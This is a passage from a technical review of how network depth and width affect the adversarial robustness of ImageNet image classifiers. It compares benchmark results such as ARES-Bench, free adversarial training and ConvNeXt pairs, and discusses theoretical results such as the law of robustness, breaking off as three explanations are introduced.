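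Peng and colleagues also tested their recipe with multi-step training, but only on ResNet-50, an intermediate design and the final design, each with about 26 million parameters. The networks ranked in the same order, with PGD-10 accuracies of 39.66%, 45.67% and 48.19%. But both improved designs combine the new depths with other changes. They reported no multi-step result for the depth change alone, so we don't know how much of its three-point gain would remain.

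### Whether depth helps robustness in particular

Neither ImageNet study reports results for standard-trained versions of its networks, so the sweeps can show that a deeper arrangement improves robustness, but not that it helps adversarial training more than standard training.

Peng and colleagues note that RegNet, a family of networks designed for standard accuracy, uses more blocks in each successive stage except the last. One of these networks, with only 15 million parameters, reached 33.85% under the one-step recipe, slightly more than the 26-million-parameter 5-8-13-1 network reached before its other improvements. An arrangement that works well for ordinary classification may therefore be a good starting point for adversarial training too.

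Better depths and widths seem to improve the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by more than the rise in clean accuracy explains. In the repeated runs, the new depths and widths raised clean accuracy by 1.80 points and robust accuracy by 3.28. If the ratio of robust to clean accuracy had stayed at ResNet-50's 54.6%, better clean accuracy would have accounted for about 1.0 of the 3.28 points. Most of the gain therefore came from resisting the attack on images that the network could already classify. By the same calculation, better clean accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the gain in Xie and Yuille's depth series, but the attacks and training recipes differ too much to compare the two shares closely.

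More recent ImageNet work doesn't appear to vary depth and width while keeping the number of parameters fixed. *Generalist++* (2025) trains a ResNet-50 and a wide version of it with three attack steps, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) trains for 50 epochs with two, but neither makes this comparison.

Repeating the seven-network RobArch sweep with two attack steps and 50 epochs would take roughly five times as much computation as the original, because each network would need about 150 forward and backward passes over the training set instead of 30. Training the same networks on clean images for 50 epochs would add only a third more computation, and it would show whether the best depth is greater for adversarial training than for clean training.

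## Depth effects in independently trained ImageNet models

Several groups have adversarially trained ImageNet networks that differ mainly in depth. In each case the deeper network was more robust, though the size of the gain varies a lot. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 added 4 points of robust accuracy in one study and nearly 13 in another. None of these networks has much more than 150 layers, so they can't be used to confirm Xie and Yuille's results at 638 layers. But some were tested with AutoAttack, which nobody appears to have run on the 638-layer series, and several have counterparts with standard training.

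### Three ResNets under AutoAttack

The largest depth effect comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), whose *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* later appeared in the International Journal of Computer Vision. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, compares 55 ImageNet models. They did their own adversarial training of the four networks below, using a three-step attack at ε = 4 for 95 epochs, and tested them with untargeted attacks at the same ε.

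| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy, standard training (%) | Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 75.9 | 66.1 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 42 | 77.3 | 70.4 | 46.5 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 57 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 49.6 | 46.7 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 66 | 81.5 | 70.1 | 44.6 | 39.3 |

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 12.6 points from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, while clean accuracy under standard training rose by 2.3 points. These gains removed 19.1% of ResNet-50's robust error and 9.5% of its clean error, so the robust gain is about twice the clean gain as a share of error, compared with about five times in percentage points. Per doubling of blocks, robust accuracy rose by 7.8 points from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 and by 7.5 points from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152, with no clear sign of levelling off.

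In networks of up to 152 layers, the gain from depth also grows with the strength of the attack, from 10.1 points under the one-step FGSM attack to 10.9 under PGD-100 and 12.6 under AutoAttack.

Most of the gain in robust accuracy from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 came from better resistance to attack. On the images used for the attacks, ResNet-50 kept 51% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-152 kept 65%. If that ratio had stayed at 51%, the deeper network's better clean accuracy would have raised its robust accuracy by only 2.7 points. In the series from 152 to 638 layers, most of the gain came from better clean accuracy. The budgets and attacks differ, but adding depth may improve resistance to attack more when networks are still fairly shallow.

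### ResNet-152 against a wide ResNet-50

Wide-ResNet-50 has the same 16 blocks as ResNet-50, with twice as many channels in the 3 × 3 convolution of each block. It needs about as much computation as ResNet-152 and has somewhat more parameters. It therefore comes close to the control that Xie and Yuille's experiment lacked, though at a much smaller size. (The parameter counts in the table seem to use units of 2²⁰, so the usual figures are about 5% higher, at 60 and 69 million for these two networks.)

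ResNet-152 was 7.4 points more robust than the wide network under AutoAttack. ResNet-101 was 2.9 points more robust, even though it has only about two thirds of the wide network's parameters. With similar compute, depth helped adversarial training considerably more than width did.

Under standard training the order reverses, with 81.5% for the wide network and 78.2% for ResNet-152. This comparison probably isn't fair, because Liu, Dong and colleagues collected most of their standard models from elsewhere and training recipes have improved a lot. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training benefits more from depth than standard training does. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) raised ResNet-50's standard accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% just by using a newer training recipe. That 2.7-point gain is larger than the 2.3 points from tripling the network's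 blocks.

Among the standard models, the three ordinary ResNets probably share one older training recipe, since their accuracies are within 0.3 points of those of the original weights in torchvision, a widely used model library. The benchmark's Wide-ResNet-50 seems to use a newer recipe, since it scores three points higher than torchvision's original version (78.5%). With the older recipe, Wide-ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 (78.3%) are practically tied.

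A tie under standard training and a gap of 7.4 points under adversarial training would still be good evidence that depth matters specifically for robustness. The evidence is limited, though, because each network was trained only once and the wide network is only partly widened. It has more channels inside each block but passes the same number between blocks. The sweeps at a fixed number of parameters also favoured networks deeper than ResNet-50, but by only about three points.

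### How much the benchmark's figures can bear

Attacking a network with AutoAttack is slow, so the robust accuracies in ARES-Bench come from 1,000 validation images. An accuracy near 45% on that many images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If each network had been tested on its own random sample, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The gain from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 is nearly six times that, but the gain from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 is only twice that. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since all the networks were tested on the same images and an unusually hard image tends to lower all their accuracies.

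The ARES-Bench sample seems to have been slightly easy. Singh and colleagues report AutoAttack results on 5,000 images for six of the ARES-Bench models, and their scores are 1.0 to 3.6 points lower. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between depths.

At least one independent check has confirmed the scores for four of the models. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) re-ran the tests on the same 1,000 images. The four models included ResNet-101 but not ResNet-50 or ResNet-152.

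Differences between training runs are a bigger worry than the number of images. ARES-Bench includes two more ResNet-50s that other groups trained for robustness. They scored 30.9% and 36.9% under AutoAttack, while the benchmark's own ResNet-50 scored 34.1%. This 6.0-point spread among networks with the same architecture is larger than the gain from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152. ResNet-152 scored 12.6 points higher than the benchmark's own ResNet-50, but 9.8 points higher than the best ResNet-50.

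The 152-layer network from *Feature Denoising*, which has extra denoising layers, also shows how comparing models from different groups can mislead. It scored 41.0% at ε = 4, less than the benchmark's own ResNet-101. But it was trained at ε = 16, and it does better than the benchmark's ResNet-152 at larger budgets such as ε = 8. Anyone who compared it with ResNet-101 only at ε = 4 would conclude that depth doesn't help.

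### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained the same three depths with a much cheaper method. Instead of separate backward passes for the attack and the weights, free training uses a single one to get the gradients for both. The perturbation changes by

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big)$$

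while the weights take their usual step. One such update makes a weak attack, so the method passes each batch through the network m times in a row and carries the perturbation over from one pass to the next. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total cost close to that of standard training.

With m = 4 and ε = 4, accuracy under an untargeted PGD-100 attack was 31.8% at 50 layers, 34.3% at 101 and 36.0% at 152. That is 2.5 points per doubling of blocks, a third of the rate in ARES-Bench. The reported percentages come in steps of 0.002, which implies that the test used all 50,000 validation images, so sampling error isn't an issue. The gain from 50 to 152 layers is 4.2 points under both PGD-10 and PGD-100.

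Clean accuracy rose by 4.2 points too, from 60.2% to 64.4%. Shafahi and colleagues did not train standard versions of the two deeper networks, but the standard ResNets in ARES-Bench gained 2.3 points over the same range of depths. Adversarial training therefore gained more in percentage points. However, depth removed a smaller share of its error, 6.1% of the robust error compared with 9.5% of the error under standard training. On the log-odds scale, adversarial training again gained more, by a factor of about 1.4. Because the direction of the difference depends on the scale, these results are weak evidence that adversarial training has a special need for depth.

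It isn't clear why the effect is so much smaller than in ARES-Bench. Free training uses a quarter as many epochs, which may leave the deeper networks undertrained. The two recipes also differ in data augmentation, the random changes to training images that make a network less likely to memorize them. The ARES-Bench recipe apparently included Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and RandAugment, which applies random distortions. Shafahi and colleagues avoided such additions to keep their comparisons simple. Heavily altered images are harder to fit, and a deeper network may fit them better, but nobody has tested this explanation on these networks.

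A deeper network was also a reasonable substitute for a stronger training attack. ResNet-152 with free training reached 36.0%, and ResNet-50 with ordinary two-step adversarial training reached 36.3%. ResNet-152 took about 2.4 times as long to train as a ResNet-50 with free training, and the two-step method took about 3.5 times as long. But ResNet-152 needs about three times as much compute as ResNet-50 to run after training.

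### ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S

ConvNeXt, the network family from *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, allows a cleaner comparison. Liu, Mao and colleagues started from ResNet and adopted design choices from vision transformers, such as larger convolution kernels and fewer normalization layers. The two smallest models, ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S, have the same stage widths and differ only in the third stage, which has 9 blocks in ConvNeXt-T and 27 in ConvNeXt-S. The extra blocks double the total from 18 to 36 and roughly double the computation.

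Singh and colleagues adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S for 50 epochs at ε = 4, starting from weights from standard training. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.5% for ConvNeXt-T and 52.3% for ConvNeXt-S, a gain of 5.8 points. When they repeated the comparison with a slightly different first layer, the gain was 4.9 points. Under standard training, the same added blocks raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 83.1%. With 5,000 test images, the standard error of each robust accuracy is about 0.7 points, so the gain is too large to be due to chance in the choice of images.

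Matching the training time matters here. Singh and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt-T for 300 epochs, which brought it to 48.6%, and a comparison with that network would put the gain from depth at only 3.7 points. But ConvNeXt-S did better after 50 epochs than ConvNeXt-T did after 300, with about a third of the adversarial training computation, so once the recipe was good, adding blocks was a far better use of computation than training for longer.

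### Whether width gives the same advantage

The next table compares these pairs with two in which the network gets wider but the number of blocks stays fixed. ARES-Bench includes adversarially trained ConvNeXts in three sizes (S, B and L), all with 36 blocks. ViT-S and ViT-B are vision transformers with 12 blocks each. The row for *Smooth Adversarial Training* uses that paper's ReLU networks, not those with a smooth activation function.

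| Change | Source of robust accuracy | What grew | Robust accuracy (%) | Robust error removed | Standard clean accuracy (%) | Standard error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | Liu, Dong and colleagues | Depth | 34.1 to 46.7 | 19.1% | 75.9 to 78.2 | 9.5% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | *Smooth Adversarial Training* | Depth | 33.0 to 39.4 | 9.6% | 75.9 to 78.2 | 9.5% |
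| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | Shafahi and colleagues | Depth | 31.8 to 36.0 | 6.1% | 75.9 to 78.2 | 9.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S | Singh and colleagues | Depth | 46.5 to 52.3 | 10.9% | 82.1 to 83.1 | 5.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-L | Liu, Dong and colleagues | Width | 54.3 to 60.1 | 12.7% | 83.2 to 84.3 | 6.5% |
| ViT-S to ViT-B | Liu, Dong and colleagues | Width | 43.7 to 49.7 | 10.7% | 79.8 to 81.8 | 9.9% |

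The three ResNet rows share the standard accuracies from ARES-Bench, and the attacks differ between sources.

Adversarial training gained more percentage points than standard training in every row, including both rows for width. In ConvNeXt, its relative reduction in error was also about twice as large, whether the network became deeper or wider. Judging by these pairs, the contrast that Xie and Yuille drew between the two kinds of training seems to apply to network size in general, not just to depth.

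Adding depth may still take less computation than adding width for the same gain. Doubling ConvNeXt's blocks added 5.8 points at 1.9 times the computation, and doubling its width also added 5.8 points, but at four times the computation. However, the width comparison started from a larger and more robust network, where further gains are probably harder to get. The results also come from two groups that used different training recipes.

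The standard column also depends on the training recipe. The vision transformer accuracies in the table are from Liu, Mao and colleagues' comparison of well-tuned models. ARES-Bench's standard versions are much weaker, at 74.4% and 75.8%. With those, the share of error removed under standard training falls from 9.9% to 5.5%, and adversarial training again appears to benefit twice as much as standard training.

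I left out XCiT, another transformer family in the benchmark, for a similar reason. Its adversarially trained versions have 12 blocks, but ARES-Bench's parameter counts match the 24-block versions, so the standard and adversarial networks are probably different architectures.

### What training changes do at a fixed depth

Changes that leave the architecture alone can raise robustness by as much as a large increase in depth. Singh and colleagues improved the training of ConvNeXt-T one step at a time:

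| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Random initial weights, simple cropping, 50 epochs | 64.0 | 37.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Starting from standard-trained weights | 69.4 | 41.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | With heavy data augmentation as well | 71.0 | 46.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | For 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | As in the third row | 74.1 | 52.3 |

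The training changes added 11.5 points, twice as much as doubling the number of blocks did. These changes used no images from outside ImageNet's usual training set. Starting from weights pre-trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, made almost no difference.

The first two changes depend on each other. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation from random initial weights, training failed. A network already trained to classify clean images starts with a low clean loss, which helps it through the early stages of adversarial training. It can then benefit from the more varied images.

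Liu, Dong and colleagues found a similar effect in Swin-S, a transformer that processes images in stages of decreasing resolution, much like a ResNet. Better augmentation and a few smaller changes raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 48.7% to 55.6%. Mixup alone accounted for 5.2 of those 6.9 points.

A poor setting can lower robust accuracy even more. When Singh and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, to ten times its original strength, the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T with a modified first layer fell from 47.5% to 27.5%. A training recipe that suits one depth and not another could therefore create or hide a depth effect as large as those in these tables. Few of these studies report tuning their settings separately for each depth.

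The choice of activation function matters about as much as depth. The smooth activation function in *Smooth Adversarial Training* raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 9.3 points, more than the 6.4 points from going to ResNet-152. It adds no layers and hardly any computation, and is meant to make the gradients more useful for both the attack and the weight updates during training.

These results don't support treating depth and good training as substitutes for each other. Depth added less after the switch to a smooth function, but ConvNeXt-S still scored 5.8 points higher than ConvNeXt-T with pre-training and heavy augmentation already in place.

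Better recipes also improve standard training, but by less. The newer recipe that added 2.7 points to ResNet-50's accuracy removed 11% of its error, while the three training changes removed 18% of ConvNeXt-T's robust error. Adversarial training seems to have more room for improvement of almost every kind, and adding depth is one of several ways to improve it.

### The strongest models in late 2026

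The most robust ImageNet models have become much larger since 2019, mostly without becoming deeper. RobustBench is the usual leaderboard for ε = 4. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 30 of RobustBench's ImageNet models with standard-trained ones. The top-ranked model had 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy, and the newest entry dated from 2024.

The leading entry combines the large transformer Swin-L with MeanSparse, a method that modifies a trained network by suppressing small deviations of its features from their average. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the Swin-L and measured its robust accuracy at 62.3% on their own, slightly easier set of 1,000 images. Swin-L has 24 blocks, the same number as Swin-S and Swin-B, and is larger only because it is wider. On those 1,000 images, its robust accuracy was 6.7 points higher than that of Swin-S, the narrowest of the three.

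The best convolutional network in ARES-Bench, ConvNeXt-L, reached 60.1% with 36 blocks. Each block has three convolutions, so the network has about 113 weighted layers, fewer than ResNet-152. ConvNeXt-S, which is as deep as ConvNeXt-L, has slightly fewer parameters than ResNet-152 but was 7.6 points more robust on the same images. Newer designs have done more for robustness than ResNet-152's extra layers.

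The leaderboard that Bunzel examined does not include a still stronger model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues introduced AdvXL, a long, low-compute phase of adversarial training followed by a short, intensive one. They used it to train ViT-g, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. The model reached about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4, which was 11.4 points above the previous record.

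ViT-g has 40 blocks, compared with 12 in ViT-B, so some of that improvement could come from depth. But ViT-g is also nearly twice as wide as ViT-B, and AdvXL used far more data than earlier work. Because these factors changed together, the record shows how much scale can improve adversarial training but not how much depth contributed.

EfficientNet-L1, the best network in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, reached 58.6% robust accuracy, measured with PGD. This result also doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because larger EfficientNets increase depth, width and image resolution together.

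There is little sign of a return to very deep networks. In a study published in November 2026, Reznik and colleagues chose four ARES-Bench networks to represent the state of the art in adversarially robust ImageNet classification: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. None has more than 36 blocks, while ResNet-638 has 212.

One reason may be that robust training now relies so heavily on architectures and weights developed for standard training. The larger ConvNeXts, from S to XL, all have 36 blocks and differ only in width, because their designers were aiming for standard accuracy. Singh and colleagues' method also starts from standard-trained weights, which are easy to download for well-known architectures. Using it on a ConvNeXt with 100 or 200 blocks would first require doing the standard training as well.

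## Theory and probing experiments on what robustness demands of a network

Theorists have proved that robust classification can require a larger or more complicated function than ordinary classification, but none of the results below shows that it requires hundreds of layers. Most concern the number of parameters, which can also be increased by widening the network. The few formulas that favour depth rest on assumptions that are hard to defend for trained networks. Experiments could settle more, but the series that goes up to 638 layers lacks the most useful measurement, which is how well networks of different depths fit their adversarial training images.

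### A straight boundary and a bent one

Mądry and colleagues argue that a robust boundary has to go around whole boxes instead of single points. For example, if class A has two points at (−3, 1) and (3, 1) and class B has one at (0, 0), the horizontal line at height ½ separates the classes. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to ε = 1, every point becomes a box two units wide, and the line cuts all three boxes.

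No other straight line does better. The attacker can move the two A points down to (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Any line that keeps both on the A side also keeps every point between them there, including (0, 0), which belongs to B.

A robust classifier exists, because the boxes don't overlap. It can answer A whenever |x₁| > 1.5, where x₁ is the horizontal coordinate. But this function bends, so the network needs a nonlinear unit such as a ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0). Two ways of building it are

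$$|x_1| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad |x_1| = x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$$

The first puts two units side by side, and the second is a residual block with one unit and a shortcut. Robustness made the function more complex, but either added width or added depth can provide that complexity.

Depth helps when a function has to bend many times in a regular pattern. Taking the absolute value folds the line in half. If the network subtracts a constant and folds again, the number of straight pieces doubles, so ten folds in sequence can produce 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 ReLU units to match this. But this would explain a special need for depth in adversarial training only if fitting the boxes around the training points required such a pattern in the decision boundary and fitting the points alone did not. Nobody has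 shown this for ImageNet.

### Accurate classifiers that are too simple to be robust

Xie and Yuille cited two theoretical papers in support of their depth result. In one of them, *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), Nakkiran constructed tasks on which simple classifiers are accurate but can't be robust.

The first task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each of n input coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are linear: they take a weighted sum of the coordinates and report its sign. Nakkiran proved three things about this task:

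- Some linear classifier has an error that shrinks exponentially with n, both on clean inputs and under random noise.
- Every linear classifier has an adversarial error above some positive constant that doesn't depend on n.
- A nonlinear classifier has an adversarial error that shrinks exponentially with n.

Suppose n is 100,000, fewer than the 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet input. The sum of the coordinates, multiplied by y, averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost never wrong. Random noise of up to 0.05 per coordinate, or about 6 on the 0 to 255 scale, typically shifts the sum by about 9. An attacker with the same limit can push every coordinate in the harmful direction and shift the sum by 5,000, which reverses nearly every answer.

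(The theorem covers budgets from 0.01 to 1, but the average of each coordinate times y is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the proof needs a budget above 0.02.)

A linear classifier can resist small perturbations only by giving up accuracy. If it uses a single coordinate, no perturbation smaller than 1 changes its output, but it is right only 51% of the time. A nonlinear classifier can round every coordinate to −1 or +1 before adding them up, which removes the perturbation. The rounding takes one extra layer, about as wide as the input.

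In Nakkiran's second task, the gap in complexity between ordinary and robust classifiers is exponential. The input contains random bits z and an extra coordinate equal to εg(z), where the function g is very hard to compute. The label is g(z). An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra coordinate, but an attacker with budget ε can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to compute g from z. If every algorithm for g takes exponential time, so does every robust classifier.

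One could turn this construction into an argument for depth by choosing a g that deep networks compute easily and shallow ones don't, but the need for depth would then come from the choice of g, and we would learn nothing about photographs. Nakkiran presented the tasks as proof that robustness can require more complex classifiers, not as evidence that it does in practice, and conceded that functions as hard as g are unlikely to appear in nature.

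### The capacity that robust fitting needs

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) measured capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way.

The theorem concerns n points in d dimensions, any two of them more than 2δ apart. If a class of functions can correctly label the whole ball of radius δ around each point, for every such set of points and every choice of two-class labels, then its VC dimension is at least a constant times nd. A four-layer network can fit the points alone with a much smaller VC dimension, of order n log n.

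Gao and colleagues concluded that robust networks need to be wider. Their own formula doesn't single out width, however. For ReLU networks with W weights in H layers, the largest possible VC dimension is roughly

$$H\,W\log W$$

so layers count twice, once directly and once through the weights they add. ResNet-638 has 4.2 times as many layers as ResNet-152 and up to four times as many weights, which makes the product of H and W up to 17 times as large. Doubling the width of ResNet-152 would also give it four times as many weights but no more layers, so the product would grow only fourfold.

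This is the closest either paper comes to an argument for depth, but it is a weak one. VC dimension describes what a network could fit with ideal weights and arbitrary labels, but ImageNet's labels are far from arbitrary, and training may never find the ideal weights. The theorem also gives only a necessary capacity, so a network that exceeds it may still not be robust. Xie and Yuille cited the theorem in support of their experiment, and Gao and colleagues cited the experiment as evidence that depth matters, so the two groups' findings confirm each other less than it might seem.

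*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives a theoretical construction of a network that memorizes N points robustly with about d + √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The network's width is nearly constant and its depth is about √N, or about 1,100 for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

Each weight in this construction may need around √N bits of precision, or about 1,100 bits for ImageNet, while real networks use 16 or 32. The perturbations must also be small compared with the distances between the points. By the formula above, the network's capacity is of order d√N + N, far below the Nd that robust fitting needs when balls of different classes may almost touch. The construction proves that extreme depth can replace parameters, but training is very unlikely to find anything like it.

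### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, bounded a network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how sensitive its output can be to a change in its input. For n training examples in d dimensions and a network with p parameters, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A network with about n parameters may be able to fit the data, but it takes about nd to fit them smoothly.

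The theorem assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that the network fits them with error below the noise level, so it has partly memorized the noise. The network's parameters can't be astronomically large, and its output must vary smoothly with them. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of a random input almost always stays close to its average. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

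The proof idea is short. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. Isoperimetry makes its output nearly constant over most inputs, so it has little chance of matching n random labels, at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of eᵖ different functions. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about

$$e^{p}\cdot e^{-nd/L^2}$$

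which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

This argument doesn't involve the number of layers, and smooth fitting doesn't need many. To show that the bound is essentially the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke placed one smooth bump at each training point, scaled it by the point's label, and added the bumps together. This construction takes n(d + 1) parameters and amounts to a single hidden layer.

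Depth enters when they apply the law to a network with D layers. The bound becomes the first of these two expressions:

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{D\,p}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\,\log B}}$$

Read literally, the first expression favours putting parameters into depth, because the bound falls as D grows. But D appears only because each layer might stretch its input, and these stretches can multiply across layers. The second expression replaces D with the logarithm of B, where B is a limit on the product of the stretching factors. If training keeps that product moderate, the advantage of depth almost disappears. Keeping it moderate helps make a network robust, although a large product doesn't by itself force a large Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke knew of no example in which depth brings the full advantage, and they left the role of depth an open question.

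They also estimated how large a robust ImageNet network would have to be, though they called the estimate highly speculative. Using 14 million images and assuming an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, they got 10 to 100 billion parameters. With the 1.28 million images in the usual training set, the estimate drops to between 1 and 10 billion. ResNet-638 probably has at most 240 million parameters.

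If the estimate is roughly right, all five networks in the depth series were too small, and robustness should have kept rising as they grew. But the estimate gives equal reason to expect gains from width. It also requires large assumptions, because the law concerns training error and the overall length of a perturbation, while the ImageNet tests measure accuracy on new images with a limit on how much each pixel can change.

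### Extensions of the law in 2026

Newer results change the law's conditions but still concern network size. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) extends the law to classifiers. A Lipschitz constant can be misleading for classifiers because multiplying all the class scores by ten changes the constant but not the predictions, so the paper uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead. A classifier that fits its training data closely and keeps this distance large again needs about nd parameters. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew as networks got wider.

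Another extension, *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026), relaxes the isoperimetry condition. It proves the same bound for data with heavier tails, provided that the network isn't too large for its training set. By the paper's constants, the limit is at most 16 parameters per training example, or about 20 million for ImageNet, which is fewer than ResNet-50 has. For larger networks the paper proves a weaker bound, under which smooth fitting might take only about n√d parameters instead of nd. For some data and extremely large networks, this weaker bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. How large a network must be for robustness therefore depends a good deal on the distribution of the images, which nobody knows for ImageNet.

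In theory, the number of layers matters when weights can be arbitrarily large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m), however large its weights are. This bound doesn't hold in general for three layers, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that violates it. However, their construction needs an activation function that they couldn't describe explicitly and a number of terms that is doubly exponential in d. Shmalo also shows that a two-layer network with 2n neurons can fit n well-separated points in a high dimension with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n.

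### A result in which depth does harm

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Robustness in deep learning: The good (width), the bad (depth), and the ugly (initialization)* that depth can help or hurt robustness, depending on the network's random initial weights. This conclusion seems to contradict the depth series.

They define robustness as an average, drawing a random point from a ball around each input and using the gradient at the input to approximate how much the network's output changes. This measures robustness to random noise, which doesn't imply robustness to an attack of the same size, as the CIFAR-10 figures showed.

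The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks without shortcuts or normalization layers. It also assumes lazy training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. For L layers of width m, with d inputs and o outputs, the bounds on the average change are

| Initialization | Variance of the hidden weights | Bound on the output change per unit of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/m | $\left(\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}\right)\left(\sqrt{2}/2\right)^{L-2}$ |
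| He | 2/m | $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}$ |

With He initialization, a common choice for ResNets, more layers raise the bound. With a width of 10,000 and ten outputs, going from 10 to 20 layers makes the bound nearly 800 times as large, because L³, the cube of the number of layers, comes close to the width and the exponential factor no longer keeps the first term small. If the width is much greater than L³, depth has almost no effect on the bound. For a 638-layer network, L³ is about 260 million, while the widest layers in a standard ResNet have 2,048 channels.

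With LeCun initialization, the bound shrinks as layers are added, by a factor of 16 over the first ten layers and 512 over the first twenty. But before training, each layer also shrinks the signal by the same factor of about 1.4, so the network's outputs become less sensitive partly because they are getting smaller.

These are upper bounds, so a larger one doesn't prove that a network is more sensitive. Zhu and colleagues also analysed training in which the weights move substantially, but only for two-layer networks, where depth doesn't vary. Adversarial training on ImageNet runs for many epochs, on networks with shortcuts and normalization, and trains them directly against worst-case perturbations. The theorem assumes none of this, so it isn't much evidence against the rise from 152 to 638 layers.

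### Filters that work for both kinds of image

An experiment by Xie and Yuille bears more directly on whether ResNet-152 was too small. They took a ResNet-152 trained only on adversarial images, froze its convolutional filters and retuned the batch normalization layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, compared with 78.9% for standard training of the whole network.

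Retuning the batch normalization layers recovered 10.7 of the 16.6 points of clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. These layers hold only a tiny share of the learned weights, so the filters must already have extracted most of the features needed to classify the additional images that the network got right after retuning. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from how the network scaled and combined its features, rather than from a lack of capacity to represent them.

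This weakens one argument for underfitting, that ResNet-152's clean accuracy was low under adversarial training because the network had no capacity left. The retuned network reached much higher clean accuracy with the same filters. The group-normalized ResNet-152 also weakens the argument, since it reached 67.5% on clean images, about the same as the adversarially trained ResNet-638, although its robust accuracy was 7.7 points lower. The remaining 5.9-point gap between the retuned network and standard training could still reflect a shortage of capacity.

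In the reverse experiment, Xie and Yuille froze the filters of a standard network and retuned its batch normalization on adversarial images, and accuracy under PGD-2000 was 0%. This fits Nakkiran's second task, where a standard network can rely on features that predict the label well but that a small perturbation destroys. Rescaling those features doesn't create the more robust ones that the network never learned. The complete failure may be specific to a large budget on ImageNet, since Walter and colleagues got some robustness on CIFAR-10 by adversarially tuning only the batch normalization layers.

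So adversarially trained filters can work for both clean and adversarial images, even if the two-domain hypothesis is right that the two have different statistics. The experiment doesn't show that the filters work well for both with a single setting of batch normalization, because Xie and Yuille didn't report the retuned network's robust accuracy. The network may have lost most of its robustness when it gained clean accuracy.

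The retuning experiment also leaves the effect of depth open, because it used only one depth. Repeating it on ResNet-638 would take little compute compared with training that network. If retuning raised the network's clean accuracy well above 73%, the deeper network's filters would contain more useful information. If accuracy stopped at about 73%, the extra layers would mainly help the network use similar information under a single setting.

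### Three explanations of the gain from depth

The theory and the filter experiment leave at least three reasons why deeper networks might do better in adversarial training.

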